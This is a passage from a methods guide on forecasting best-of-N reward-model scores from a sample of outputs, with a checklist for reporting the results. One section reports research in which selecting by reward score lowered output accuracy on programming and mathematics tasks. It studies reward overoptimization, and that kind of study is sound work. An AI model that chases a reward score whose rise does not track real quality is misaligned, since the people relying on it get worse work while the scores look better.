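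The objection matters little in the experiments of Raman and colleagues, because no prompt can receive more than 240 outputs in total, less than three times the first sample. They also found that normal and skew-normal curves fitted to all the scores did worse than kernel density estimation for most model pairs, but they did not include a curve fitted only to the upper tail in that comparison. Their method did less well for one pair whose scores were mostly left-skewed, probably because the long lower tail inflates the standard deviation, which makes the bumps too wide at the top. Kernel density estimation is therefore reasonable for N up to two or three times m, but not for forecasting V_1000 from 50 scores.

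### Whether the highest-scoring outputs are good

If the quality of each output in the pool is known, the same back-test can measure how the quality of the selected output changes with N. This matters because even a perfect forecast of the score does not show that the output is good. The analyst sorts the outputs by score, replaces each score in the subset-average formula with that output's quality, and keeps the weights unchanged. Aouad and colleagues used this method to evaluate the outputs selected with their small reward models.

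*Whether or Where?* gives examples of output quality falling as the reward score rises. On a set of programming tasks, the accuracy of outputs chosen by the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three other reward models, selection reduced accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. On mathematics problems, a reward model that was given only the answers, not the questions, performed best at N = 4 and lost 6 points by N = 256. Control experiments in the paper suggest that both the missing question and the changed input format contributed to that fall.

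### What to report

- The language model and its sampling settings, the reward model, any transformation or rounding of the scores, and how the prompts were chosen.
- The number of outputs m and of tail scores for each prompt, the fitting method, and whether the threshold was fixed in advance.
- The forecast for each N with an interval, stating whether the interval is for V_N or for the best score in one batch.
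- The exponential forecast for the same N, and the Gaussian forecast without the highest score.
- A Q–Q plot with a simulated envelope, the bootstrap p-value, and the number of prompts tested.
- The bias, spread and coverage in the back-test, with the pool size and the largest N it could check. If there was no back-test, the report should say so.
- The measured quality of the highest-scoring outputs, or a statement that nobody has measured it.
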